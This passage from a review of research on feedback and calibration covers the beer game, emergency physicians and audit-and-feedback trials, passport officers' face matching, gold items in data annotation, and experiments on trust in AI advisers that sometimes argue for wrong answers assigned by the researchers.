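Sterman's players each played only once, so his results don't show whether people can learn the game with practice. In two experiments by Fu and Gonzalez, people who played it repeatedly improved significantly. The students in Paich and Sterman's markets also improved, but largely by memorizing the size of the market. Practice in a simulation is therefore more likely to carry over to real work if conditions change between rounds, so that players can't rely on numbers they remember.

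Presenting the same feedback in a different format seems to help less. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), participants' explanations of their decisions showed that they were aware of what made the task complex, but they couldn't cope with that complexity under either of the two formats tested.

A formula can help greatly, but it has to be better than the one people already use. Formulas fitted to each of Goldberg's clinicians were more accurate than the clinicians because they removed inconsistency. In the beer game, Sterman found that replacing players with models of their own ordering cut costs by only about 5%, while using the best values of α and β cut them by 90%. The players' main problem was therefore their ordering policy rather than inconsistency in applying it.

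Watching a skilled performer may help people learn when feedback on outcomes doesn't. In a 2005 experiment by Cleotilde Gonzalez, people ran a simulated water system under time pressure. Those who watched replays of a highly skilled operator improved, and they kept performing better after the replays stopped. Detailed feedback on participants' own results didn't have this effect. A replay shows learners what to do, but all they can tell from a bad result is that something went wrong earlier.

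### Students, short games and experienced managers

These experiments measure skill, not calibration, since participants didn't state probabilities. The players' mistaken sketches of customer demand show that they misunderstood what had happened, but don't show how sure they were.

Most participants were also students playing for small stakes. Each beer game player put in $1 and could win about $4. Sterman had records of 48 games but discarded 37 because of bookkeeping errors. The remaining teams were slightly better than average, so if anything his figures understate how badly people play.

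Real companies have software that lists every outstanding order, and Sterman doesn't believe that individual managers forget what they have on order. He thinks whole industries are more likely to make this error. In commercial construction, for example, each developer responds to a shortage of offices without knowing how many others are already building. American production figures for 1947–87 look somewhat like the game's results, because output of materials varied more around its trend (10.0%) than output of consumer goods did (6.2%). But business cycles have many causes, so this is weak evidence about how managers order.

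A few of these studies have included experienced managers, and their experience didn't protect them from the effects of delay. Rahmandad and Gary (2020), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, found that longer delays pushed both managers and other participants toward strategies with quick returns. Managers were also more confident in the strategies they brought with them. When the simulated company didn't work as they expected, they kept those strategies longer and did worse than people with no management experience.

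## Trials that return outcomes to working professionals

Unlike people who ran simulated companies, emergency doctors often never learn how their decisions turned out, because the patient goes home or moves to a ward where someone else takes over. Researchers have rarely tested whether supplying these outcomes helps working professionals. In most health care trials of feedback, researchers instead tell clinicians how closely they follow guidelines, and very few of these trials measure calibration.

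### How often emergency clinicians learn outcomes

In February 2006, 231 emergency physicians at hospitals within 100 km of Ottawa estimated how often they found out what happened to patients after treating them. The typical physician heard the outcome without asking in 10% of cases and sought it out in fewer than 10%. About three-quarters seldom or never received a discharge summary for patients they had admitted. Yet they thought about half of the most important outcomes occurred after patients had left their care. The physicians were estimating from memory, and their estimates ranged from under 1% of cases to 90%.

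Ambulance crews also have trouble finding out what happened to their patients. *Types and effects of feedback for emergency ambulance staff* (Wilson, Janes and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 42% of staff had received feedback about a patient's outcome and 55% about the care they gave. One obstacle is that ambulance and hospital computer systems often aren't linked. British ambulance workers kept diaries for *Missed opportunities of feedback for emergency ambulance staff* between March and August 2022, and 100 of them recorded 374 occasions when they wanted feedback and didn't get it.

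The outcomes clinicians learn about aren't a representative sample. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* notes that doctors may learn of a wrong diagnosis from a malpractice subpoena or by running into a colleague, while a patient harmed by an error may avoid the doctor who made it. Doctors are also selective about which patients they follow up. At one teaching hospital, emergency doctors most often followed up patients who had done badly in the department, who were very ill without a clear diagnosis, or who had come back within 48 hours.

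### When silence counts as success

Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, argued in 2000 that doctors need outcomes to calibrate their judgment and become overconfident without them. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) draw on his work to explain that people often take the absence of feedback as positive feedback, so a doctor who hears nothing about a patient assumes the diagnosis was right.

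Suppose a doctor misdiagnoses 100 of her 1,000 patients and learns the outcomes of 10% of her correct diagnoses and 10% of her wrong ones. She hears about 90 successes and 10 mistakes. She correctly estimates her error rate at 10% if she counts only these cases, but at 1% if she assumes the other 900 were successes.

Croskerry's claim was an argument rather than an experimental result, but it fits the laboratory finding that people fill in missing outcomes with what they expected. He also suggested that doctors get used to the missing information, an effect he called "adaptive myopia". The Ottawa survey supports that idea less, since 97% of the physicians wanted more feedback.

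### Feedback on following guidelines

Audit and feedback is the most common way to give clinicians information about their work. Someone measures a clinician's practice over a period, compares it with a standard, and reports the result to the clinician. *Audit and feedback*, a 2025 review by Cochrane, a network that evaluates medical evidence, covers 292 randomized trials found in searches up to June 2020. Doctors received the feedback in 81% of the trials, and the most common targets were prescribing and ordering tests.

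The median effect was an increase of 2.7 percentage points in the share of cases handled as recommended. If doctors had been following a guideline for 60 patients in 100, typical feedback would have raised this to about 63. A quarter of the effects were zero or negative, and another quarter were 8.6 points or more. An average that gave more weight to larger trials was higher, at 6.2 points. Most of the programs also included other help, such as teaching or reminders, and those with more of it had larger effects.

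Some designs did better than others:

- Feedback on an individual's own practice was associated with larger effects than feedback on a team's.
- Comparing people with top performers or a benchmark was associated with larger effects, but comparing them with the average of their peers wasn't.
- Feedback did better if it involved a respected colleague the recipient already knew, allowed discussion, and came with a specific plan for improvement.

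These findings mostly come from comparing different trials, which also differed in other ways. That may explain why repeated feedback was, surprisingly, associated with smaller effects. For example, researchers may have chosen to repeat feedback where habits were hardest to change. Trials that tested feedback designs against each other do support showing people how they compare with their peers.

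Clinicians also don't always act on the results that most need attention. *Impact of provider feedback on quality improvement in rehabilitation services* reports that institutions given their own results alongside benchmarks didn't significantly improve on the measures with the most room for improvement. Earlier studies suggest that people sometimes consider a poor result good enough, think the measure unimportant, or see no practical way to improve.

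Even successful audit and feedback may do little for calibration, because comparing doctors' decisions with a guideline doesn't show them whether their judgments about patients were correct. Suppose a doctor learns that she prescribes antibiotics to 60% of patients with a cough, while the best-performing doctors prescribe them to 30%. She has a reason to prescribe less, but she doesn't know which of her patients had pneumonia or whether her 80% estimates were right 80% of the time.

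Feedback of this kind can change how often doctors do something without improving their judgment about when to do it. *Audit and feedback to change diagnostic image ordering practices* found that feedback probably slightly reduces the number of scans doctors request, but found no clear evidence that the remaining requests are more appropriate. Doctors may be cutting necessary and unnecessary scans at about the same rate. Similarly, the Canadian analysts who took the calibration course became less confident in all their judgments.

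### Feedback on what happened to patients

Wilson and colleagues searched for studies of any kind of feedback to ambulance staff and found 48, of which 42 described a feedback program. Thirty-one of these programs used audit and feedback, and four combined it with patients' outcomes. Only one gave outcomes alone. In that program, ambulance crews told their dispatchers what was actually wrong with the patient.

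Across the 30 studies with enough data, feedback improved performance by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. However, none of the studies was a randomized trial, and most compared performance before and after feedback began, so other changes over the same period could have contributed. When a study reported several effects of one type, Wilson and colleagues used the largest, which probably inflated the average. The results also varied so much that the effect of a new program could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.64 to 1.64. Results for clinical decisions were more consistent, with an average gain of 0.47, but they came from only six studies.

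Chern and colleagues tested outcome feedback more directly in a Taiwanese emergency department in 2001. They had senior doctors review the charts every second day and telephone high-risk patients who had gone home. They kept the results to themselves for the first 15 weeks, then for the next 15 they also told the trainee doctor who had treated the patient, within two days, what had happened. The share of high-risk patients who returned because of a serious error, and then died or stayed in the hospital for more than three days, fell from 4.1% to 1.5%.

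The telephone calls can't explain the drop, because the doctors made them in both periods. But the two periods fell in different seasons, the people judging the errors knew which period it was, and the senior doctors may have given advice along with the outcomes. A search of the literature up to November 2008 found no other trial of outcome feedback in emergency medicine.

Some hospitals already provide part of this information. *The use of outcome feedback by emergency medicine physicians* describes a "return visit report" used at three emergency departments. Of the 40 physicians who answered a survey about it, 83% said they often read their reports, but another 41 didn't respond and may have been less interested. A report on return visits leaves out patients who recovered at home and those who went to another hospital, so a doctor can't use it to work out how often a diagnosis was right.

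A diagnosis can remain uncertain even after follow-up. Emergency clinicians interviewed for *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* described treating patients in case they had pneumonia, and sometimes put decisions about treatment and admission ahead of the exact diagnosis. If such a patient gets better after antibiotics, the doctor can't tell whether the patient had a bacterial infection or would have recovered anyway.

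### Passport officers and face matching

Checking whether a person matches a passport photo is a simpler test of feedback, because the right answer is certain. Practice alone seems to teach people little about this task. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested 49 officers at the Sydney passport office, who had an average of more than eight years in the job. In one test, 30 of them compared students standing at the officers' desks with photos on a screen. They accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else and rejected 6% of the genuine ones.

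Real checks are probably harder, because the photos in this test were only days old and the researchers had to choose each impostor from a small group of students, whereas a criminal can look for a document belonging to someone who looks like them. In a second test, which used pairs of photos, 27 officers were about as accurate overall as 38 students, though the officers took longer. On a standard face-matching test, the officers scored 79%, compared with 81% for the general population.

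Years of service didn't predict accuracy on any of the three tests. Groups of about 30 are too small to rule out a modest benefit from experience. But *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* also found that officers who checked an average of 60 lists of possible matches a day did no better than untrained students. Both groups made errors on about half of the lists.

White and colleagues point out that passport officers rarely learn whether their decisions were right. The officers may not realize that matching strangers' faces is hard, since everyone finds it easy to recognize people they know. However, their accuracy varied greatly, and some made no mistakes. Such differences are stable and seem to be partly inherited, so choosing people with a talent for the task may help more than giving everyone feedback.

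Most of the same researchers had already tested feedback on students. In the first experiment of White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), *Feedback training for facial image comparison*, 84 students judged 40 pairs of photos, and half of them learned after each pair whether they had been right. Accuracy in the feedback group rose from 82% on the first eight pairs to 92% on the last eight, while the students without feedback started and finished at 85%. The whole session took about ten minutes.

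The second experiment tested whether the benefit carried over to new faces. The researchers screened 1,440 students and chose 56 very good face matchers and 56 poor ones. Each student judged 168 pairs, either with or without feedback, and then a new set of much more varied photos without feedback. Among the poor matchers, those who had received feedback did better on unfamiliar faces in the new set. Their scores imply an accuracy of roughly 77%, compared with 72% for those who had received none. Feedback made no detectable difference to the good matchers' performance on the new faces.

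These results suggest that a lack of feedback was part of the officers' problem, but the participants were students, and the second test came straight after the training. Nobody checked whether the gain lasted or whether experienced officers would benefit too.

Feedback on real passport applications would also come too slowly. Suppose an officer checks 60 applicants a day and one in 1,000 is an impostor. The officer would see about 13 impostors a year and, at the error rate in the Sydney test, would accept about two. Even if investigators eventually caught both, the officer could learn little from two cases. White and colleagues therefore suggest adding short training sessions with known answers to officers' normal work. Airport security already does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to test the screeners.

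### The few trials that measured calibration

Neither Cochrane's summary of its results nor Wilson and colleagues' list of outcomes includes calibration. White and colleagues asked students how confident they were in each match and found that feedback made them more confident in correct decisions, but they didn't report how closely confidence corresponded to accuracy. Staal and colleagues describe research on feedback and calibration in diagnosis as scarce. Three small experiments have directly tested whether feedback improves calibration, with conflicting results.

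In *The Effect of Performance Standards and Medical Experience on Diagnostic Calibration Accuracy* (Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues, 2018), medical specialists and students diagnosed practice cases, and some then saw the correct diagnoses. Those who saw them were better calibrated on three new cases. But the cases were easy, so participants might have become better calibrated just by learning that they were usually right and staying confident.

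Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, used harder cases. They had 69 trainee general practitioners diagnose 12 written cases, and showed a randomly chosen half the correct diagnosis after each case. The trainees were right only 42% of the time, and feedback didn't significantly improve their calibration. When they were right, trainees who received feedback were more underconfident, with an average confidence of 5.9 out of 9, compared with 6.5 without feedback. Confidence in wrong diagnoses was almost the same in both groups, at 5.1 and 5.3. So feedback seems to have made the trainees' confidence a slightly worse guide to which diagnoses were right, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison.

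Staal and colleagues randomly assigned 125 Dutch medical interns to three groups, and each intern diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. One group received no feedback, one learned whether each answer was right, and one also received the correct diagnosis and an explanation. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback. The table treats their confidence ratings out of 10 as percentages.

| Feedback | Correct | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
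|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57% | +8 points |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 64% | −1 point |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 68% | 64% | −4 points |

Calibration improved because the interns became much more accurate while their confidence rose only a little. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the interns also got better at judging their own accuracy. Their main measure of calibration shows only how closely the interns' average confidence tracked their average accuracy, and a group can score well on it even if everyone in it is overconfident. Feedback had no apparent effect on calibration for difficult X-rays, but the test included only two of them.

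All three experiments used prepared cases and lasted a single session. A proper test of Croskerry's argument would require telling doctors what had happened to their own patients and then following their confidence over months of work.

### Costs and side effects

Collecting outcomes takes work. In the Taiwanese trial, two senior physicians reviewed every emergency chart and telephoned patients for 30 weeks. Among the Ottawa physicians, 12% mentioned extra time or work as a possible drawback of more feedback, 19% mentioned emotional harm such as sadness or lost confidence, and 5% expected to become too cautious.

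Kuhn and colleagues suggest that trainees who were confronted with their mistakes may have become more cautious about later cases, even ones they got right. One memorable mistake could have a similar effect at work. A doctor who sends home a patient with chest pain and later learns that the patient had a heart attack may start admitting almost everyone with chest pain, even if the original decision was reasonable given what the doctor knew. The risk is greater if doctors hear mainly about disasters. Including routine good outcomes would show them how often similar decisions turn out well.

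Feedback can also make people defensive. Carr explains in *Feedback, on the Learning Curve to Improved Diagnosis* that doctors dread feedback on diagnosis because it has traditionally meant being told about an error that mattered to a patient. Ambulance staff have complained that feedback focuses on the negative, and some associate it with disciplinary action, which gives them good reason to avoid finding out about their mistakes.

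When an organization uses feedback to judge people, it also gives them a reason to improve the figure rather than their work. An emergency doctor could reduce return visits by admitting more patients. A doctor judged only on calibration could score well by predicting the average risk for every patient. The Brier score would penalize that tactic, but doctors who see sicker or more puzzling patients would still get worse scores through no fault of their own.

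## Experiments on accuracy feedback for data annotators

White and colleagues suggested adding photo pairs with known answers to passport officers' work. Companies that collect data for AI systems already do something similar. They pay annotators to label examples, for instance by marking the faces in a photo or judging whether a search result fits a query. Annotators usually don't learn whether a label was right, but many companies mix in items with known answers, and some tell annotators how they did on those items. In several experiments, this feedback made annotators more accurate, mostly when it included the right answer and not just a score. Researchers have rarely asked annotators how sure they were, so little is known about whether feedback also makes them better calibrated.

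### How gold items work

An item with a known answer is called a gold item. The answer usually comes from a specialist, though requesters (the people who commission the labels) sometimes use a program to generate gold items in bulk. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, describe a typical system. Their workers judged whether products found by an online store's search engine matched what the customer had typed, and experts at the store had already judged some of the results. The system worked as follows:

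1. New workers had to pass a training round of 20 gold items before they could earn anything.
2. After that, they saw five gold items for every 20 ordinary ones.
3. When they got a gold item wrong, they saw the correct answer and the reason for it.
4. Software used their share of correct gold answers to estimate their accuracy on all their work. If it was too low, they received a warning, and if it stayed low, the software blocked them.

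This is visible gold, because workers find out afterward which items were gold and whether they answered them correctly. With hidden gold, workers never find out, so it can't teach them anything, but the requester can still use it to drop poor workers or give their answers less weight. Appen, a company with a labeling platform, uses visible gold and recommends requiring at least 70% accuracy on it.

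Gold items are expensive because they produce no new labels. If one item in five is gold, a fifth of the pay goes to answers the requester already had. One rule of thumb for hidden gold is to set the number of gold items at about the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so a worker who provides 100 labels would get about 10 gold items.

### Five ways to improve face labeling

In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues tested visible gold against four other methods. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, drew a box around every face in photos that contained between 1 and 14 faces. The researchers scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered. For example, if each box has an area of 100 and they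 share 80, they cover 120 in total, and the score is 80/120, or 67%. A missed face scored zero.

Under the standard arrangement, workers averaged 73.7% and did worse on crowded photos. They earned one rate for photos with up to seven faces and a higher rate for the rest, so within each group, more crowded photos took more work for the same pay. The other four methods were meant to fix this by matching pay to effort or dividing up the work.

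| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard arrangement | 73.7% |
| Pay per face, set in advance | 69.1% |
| Low base pay, with a bonus later for each correct face | 59.5% |
| At most three faces per task, marked from the answer key | 67.5% |
| At most three faces per task, marked by other workers | 71.7% |
| Each worker adds to the previous worker's boxes | 55.6% |
| Visible gold | 75.5% |

Only visible gold beat the standard arrangement. About one photo in five was gold, and after finishing a gold photo, workers saw how many faces they had missed, how many of their boxes matched no face, a score for each box, and the correct boxes drawn on the photo alongside their own.

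The gain of 1.8 percentage points was statistically significant, but the test treated individual submissions as independent. Only 24 people worked under the standard arrangement, and each could label as many photos as they liked, so a few unusually good or careless workers could have shifted the average. The results for the divided tasks suggest that such variation was large, because workers did four points worse when the researchers marked the faces from the answer key than when other workers marked them, though the answer key should have been at least as complete.

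Hettiachchi and colleagues then compared putting all the gold at the beginning, spacing it evenly, and starting with a lot and tapering off. Average quality was almost the same (75.5%, 75.5% and 75.7%). But when all the gold came at the beginning, quality declined as workers went on, as it did with no gold at all, while it held steady when gold kept appearing. Tapering off also used fewer gold photos, 11 in the first 100 instead of 20.

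Their final design averaged 79.3%, 5.6 points (about 7.5%) above the standard arrangement, with most of the improvement on crowded photos. The design used the tapering schedule and added several features at once. Workers could earn bonuses, and a banner showed their average score and the pay tier it put them in. Anyone who failed a gold photo immediately got another one, and the software could block workers who failed three in a row.

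### Information, warnings and pay

The final design doesn't show how much the feedback itself helped, since about two-thirds of the gain came after the researchers added the banner, bonuses and blocking. Even the simplest visible gold design warned workers that they might lose access to future tasks if they did badly. Replacing the warning with a bonus made no significant difference, but every group that received feedback also got one or the other. Some workers also left after encountering the gold photos. If they were the careless ones, the average would have risen even if nobody learned anything.

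Jin, Carman and Xie (2016), in *A Little Competition Never Hurt Anyone's Relevance Assessments*, came closer to testing information alone. Their workers judged whether documents were highly relevant, relevant or irrelevant to a search, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. Workers were right 45.4% of the time with no feedback, 43.2% when they could see their own accuracy and their group's average, and 47.9% when they saw a leaderboard. None of the differences was statistically significant.

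In a second experiment, the ten best workers in some groups received $1 each. The bonus alone barely changed accuracy (42.6%, compared with 42.2% without it). Adding a leaderboard that ranked workers by their number of correct answers raised accuracy to 46.9%. That difference wasn't significant when the researchers compared pairs of groups and corrected for the number of comparisons, although a test of all four groups together was significant. With about 30 workers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of a few percentage points.

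A larger study also found no effect on accuracy. In *Influence of deliverable evaluation feedback and additional reward on worker's motivation* (Hijikata and Ishizaki, 2025), Japanese crowdworkers looked at photos of two similar wildflowers and decided which was which. The number of workers is 645 in the abstract, but the participant table adds up to 845 in the first round. Everyone could read instructions for telling the flowers apart. After 20 photos, some workers saw their total score, and all of them could choose to do 20 more. One group could also earn 50% more by scoring at least 80%.

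| Group | First 20 photos | Next 20 photos | Chose to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score shown | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Score shown | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Score shown, with possible extra pay | 77% | 85% | 67% |

Workers improved by eight points whether or not they saw a score, probably from practice in applying the instructions. Extra pay seemed to help those who first scored below 80%. They reached 85% in the second round, compared with 80% for similar workers who saw only their score. But only 61% of them continued, compared with 80% of those who saw only their score, so the extra pay may have discouraged workers who expected to do badly.

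In both studies, workers found out how often they were right but not which answers were wrong, so they had little to learn from. A score could still have improved their calibration, as a summary of results did for Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees. Neither study would have detected this, because workers weren't asked for probabilities.

### Showing workers the right answer

Feedback has helped more when workers could see what they got wrong. In *Learning from the Crowd*, Mamykina, Smyth and colleagues had 240 workers look at photos of meals and decide whether each ingredient provided protein, fat, carbohydrate or fiber. Workers who received feedback got it only on the middle ten of twenty meals. Those who saw a dietitian's answers and explanations improved by 7.5 percentage points from the first five meals to the last five, and by 11 points on five recurring ingredients, such as beans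 and avocado. Workers who received no feedback didn't improve.

Other groups received feedback from fellow workers. Being told whether other workers thought an answer was right didn't help, perhaps because those verdicts were wrong 19% of the time, and 37% of the time for nuts. Seeing all the answers others gave, and how common each one was, raised accuracy by 3 points. People often missed one nutrient in an ingredient, and the list could remind them of it.

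Workers in this experiment also rated their confidence in their answers on a five-point scale, which can't show how overconfident anyone was. Workers who got no feedback and those who saw the dietitian's answers were both significantly more confident than the groups who got feedback from other workers. Of these two more confident groups, only the one that saw the dietitian's answers had become more accurate. This fits Croskerry's idea that people treat a lack of feedback as a sign that they were right, though seeing other people disagree may instead have made the remaining groups less confident.

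*Training Workers for Improving Performance in Crowdsourcing Microtasks* (Gadiraju, Fetahu and Kawase, 2015) tested training with 1,200 workers on four kinds of task, including spotting spam and copying text from images. Some workers trained before they started, while others received training whenever they got a question with a known answer wrong. Trained workers performed up to 5% better and finished up to 41% faster than untrained ones. The training also drove out some dishonest workers.

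For harder tasks, seeing the answer after an attempt may be a poor way to learn. In *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues gave workers questions that took several web searches to answer. They assigned more than 360 workers to each of five groups. Every group except an untrained one answered two training questions before five test questions.

| Training | Test answers correct | Finished every task | Training cost per worker |
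|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 38% | $0 |
| Answer two more questions | 54% | 19% | $2.43 |
| Answer two questions, then see an expert's solutions | 51% | 19% | $2.44 |
| Read an expert's solutions to two questions | 61% | 39% | $0.20 |
| Check other workers' solutions to two questions | 55% | 29% | $1.00 |

Visible gold, which corresponds to the third row, was the least effective kind of training. Reading the expert's solutions without first attempting the questions worked best and cost least. Doroudi and colleagues think that workers who had already tried a question used the solution to find their mistake and didn't study the expert's method. These workers did become less likely to give the answer to one step as the final answer. They did best of all the groups on a test question where this mistake was common (84% correct, compared with 67% without training), but worst on a question where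 it wasn't (26%, compared with 43%). Many people dropped out, especially from the groups with long training, so differences in who stayed may explain some of the results.

Workers may also misjudge how much they have learned. In *Exploring the Effects of Goal Setting When Training for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Rechkemmer and Yin randomly assigned trainees different kinds of goals. The goals affected how much workers thought they had learned, but not how much they actually learned or how well they worked afterward.

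### Feedback from a model that guesses

Gold feedback covers only items with known answers. *LabelAId* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead used a model to check every label for likely mistakes. Volunteers marked things that matter to wheelchair users, such as curb ramps and sidewalk obstacles, in street photos. The model used clues such as the label's distance from an intersection and whether the volunteer had zoomed in. When it predicted a mistake, the volunteer saw a prompt to confirm the label, along with a tip such as not to label driveways as curb ramps.

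In an experiment with 34 people, 89% of the labels from those who saw these messages were correct, compared with 64% from those who didn't. Most of the difference came from curb ramps. The group without messages labeled 487 things as curb ramps that weren't, while the other group made this mistake 23 times. Excluding curb ramps, 86% of labels were correct with messages and 78% without. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from clearing up one misunderstanding, which better instructions could also have done. Both groups improved by about the same amount on a quiz about sidewalk features.

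When the model questioned a label for an obstacle or a damaged surface, the volunteer had made a mistake less than 40% of the time. Volunteers kept most of the labels it questioned, but a person who trusted the model more could lose confidence in correct answers. This can't happen with gold if its answers are right. The effect on confidence is unclear. Li and colleagues report that volunteers who saw the messages were more confident, but the averages they give are 4.47 out of 5 with messages and 4.53 without. The messages may also have worked partly by making people feel watched, since eight of the 17 people who saw them felt that an AI was observing them and nobody in the other group did.

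### How the mix of gold answers affects workers

Workers use gold to learn how common each answer is, as well as how to judge individual items. To test this, Le and colleagues varied the mix of answers in the gold for five groups of workers judging the same search results. About 83% of the real results were "not matching", meaning the product was related to the search but wasn't what the customer most likely wanted. The share of gold items with this answer ranged from 8% to 84% across the groups.

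| Gold items that were "not matching" | Average accuracy of one worker | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69% | not given |
| 47% | 75% | 87.7% |
| 84% | 79% | 85% |

Individual workers were most accurate when the gold had nearly the same mix of answers as the real work. But even they were less accurate than if they had answered "not matching" every time, which would have been right 83% of the time. When the researchers combined several workers' answers by majority vote, the group with the more balanced gold produced the most accurate labels.

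This is probably because workers who expect one answer tend to miss the same exceptions. If most overlook a matching product, a majority vote can't correct the mistake. Workers trained on balanced gold make more mistakes, but different workers make different ones, which tend to cancel out. The evidence for this is limited, since only 17 to 37 workers in each group passed the training, and the difference between the two best majority votes was less than three points.

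The gold set that is best for producing labels may be bad for calibration, because it isn't representative of the real work. If half the gold items are "not matching" but five-sixths of the real results are, an annotator's score on the gold set can differ considerably from their accuracy on the real work.

### How many gold items it takes to reveal overconfidence

If a worker says she is 90% sure of each of ten gold answers and gets eight right, that is only weak evidence of overconfidence. Someone who is right 90% of the time will get eight or fewer out of ten about a quarter of the time. Bickel and Kim's formula for chance variation, with 1.96 in place of 2.576, gives a 95% interval for her true accuracy of about 49% to 94%, so it could be 90% or barely above 50%.

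Now suppose she gets 38 out of 50 right. Her observed accuracy has fallen only slightly, from 80% to 76%, but the interval is now about 63% to 86%. It no longer includes 90%, so this result is good evidence that she is overconfident. A person who was right 90% of the time would do this badly only about once in 300 tries.

To see fifty gold items, an annotator has to label 250 items if one in five is gold, or 2,500 under the square-root rule. Only answers she is 90% sure of count toward the fifty, so if these are a third of her answers, she has to label three times as many items. Most crowdworkers leave a task long before that. The requester could pool many workers' answers to learn how often a typical "90% sure" is right, but this wouldn't show which workers were overconfident.

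Blocking workers based on a few gold items is also risky. With ten gold items and a 70% cutoff, a worker who is right 80% of the time would fall below the cutoff about 12% of the time, and one who is right 60% of the time would pass about 38% of the time.

### What gold can't measure

Someone must already know the answer to a gold item, so gold is easiest to make for the questions that least need annotators. In the face-labeling experiment, the researchers left out photos with cartoon characters or statues because it wasn't clear whether these counted as faces, but an annotator doing real work would have to decide. For a question such as which laptop to buy, a requester can ask an expert to choose the better of two answers and use that choice as gold, but raters would then learn only how well they agree with the expert.

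Gold answers can also contain the requester's mistakes. If one in ten is wrong, a worker who is always right will score 90% on a yes-or-no task and appear overconfident if she says she is certain. If she sees the gold answers, she will also learn the mistakes unless she objects. Hettiachchi and colleagues recommend letting workers report faulty gold answers, which they can't do if the answers are hidden. Sometimes a gold answer reflects a convention more than a fact. Most common foods contain a little protein, fat and carbohydrate, so the dietitian in the meal experiment had to decide how much was enough to count. The workers who improved were partly learning the dietitian's cutoffs.

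Easy gold items are likely to make calibration worse. Requesters have a reason to choose clear cases, since experts agree on them. Suppose a worker gets 95% of easy items and 65% of hard ones right, and her real work is half easy and half hard. Her true accuracy is 80%, but if all the gold items are easy, her feedback scores will be about 95%. Although this feedback is prompt, clear and correct, she will be overconfident by 15 points if she believes it applies to all her work. The requester could prevent this by choosing ordinary items at random and paying experts to answer them, including the hard ones, but the experts may not agree on an answer to some of them.

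Finally, workers may learn to recognize gold. Gold items soon start to repeat if a requester has only a few, and workers can use browser plug-ins to warn each other about them. Visible gold makes this easier because workers can see which items to report. Workers who recognize gold can take care with it and rush through everything else, so their scores will reflect their careful work rather than their usual work.

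## Experiments on people judging AI answers with and without feedback

Gold items give annotators feedback on their own answers. People who ask an AI system for advice have to judge its answers, usually on a subject they don't know well, and they often never learn whether the advice was right. In most experiments on this, people either decide how far to trust an adviser over several questions or check a single answer. Raters have a third task, judging outputs for training. Feedback helped people a great deal with the simplest problem, recognizing an adviser that was always wrong, but it is far less certain how much it would help raters.

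### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on trust in advisers. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and said how sure they were. Students got only about half of the questions right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes per question, and could change their answers afterward. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to give false information.

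The adviser argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many participants then switched to its answer.

| Experiment | Feedback after each question | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
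| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, conversation | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation, and they followed the reliable adviser more often than the unreliable one. In the second, 128 students did not learn the right answers, and they followed all three advisers equally often. Because these experiments took place at different times, the researchers repeated the comparison with 420 students, randomly choosing who got feedback. They also made the adviser's job harder by changing the fifth question to one that the participant had answered correctly, with an average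 confidence of 95%, and having the adviser always argue for the wrong answer.

With feedback, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 67% of participants, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The difference without feedback is small enough to be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that a consistently wrong adviser is more convincing. But without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not detectably reduce participants' trust in the adviser.

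Participants who followed the reliable adviser in this experiment gave up a correct answer, but that wasn't necessarily unreasonable. Those who got feedback had seen the adviser answer all four questions correctly, while two of their own four confident answers were wrong because the researchers had picked the questions that way. They could therefore learn about their own accuracy as well as the adviser's, which may be why the reliable adviser persuaded more people with feedback than without it. The gap between 67% and 21% is easier to interpret, since both of those groups had the same chance to learn about their own accuracy.

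Even with feedback, people didn't make full use of what they learned. On the fifth question in the first experiment, which they were unsure about, 61% followed an adviser that had been wrong every time. They had noticed its failures and rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. When a question has just two possible answers, an adviser known to be always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the other answer.

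Participants without feedback could also tell right answers from wrong ones somewhat. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet they didn't come to distrust the adviser that kept arguing for wrong answers. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

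The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. Of the 386 American adults recruited online, 263 received advice and the rest gave it. The AI adviser was now GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, and everyone who received advice also got feedback. A good record made the AI much more persuasive but made little difference for the human advisers. They had to defend whatever answer the researchers assigned them and often knew little about it, so poor explanations may have cancelled out the benefit of a good record.

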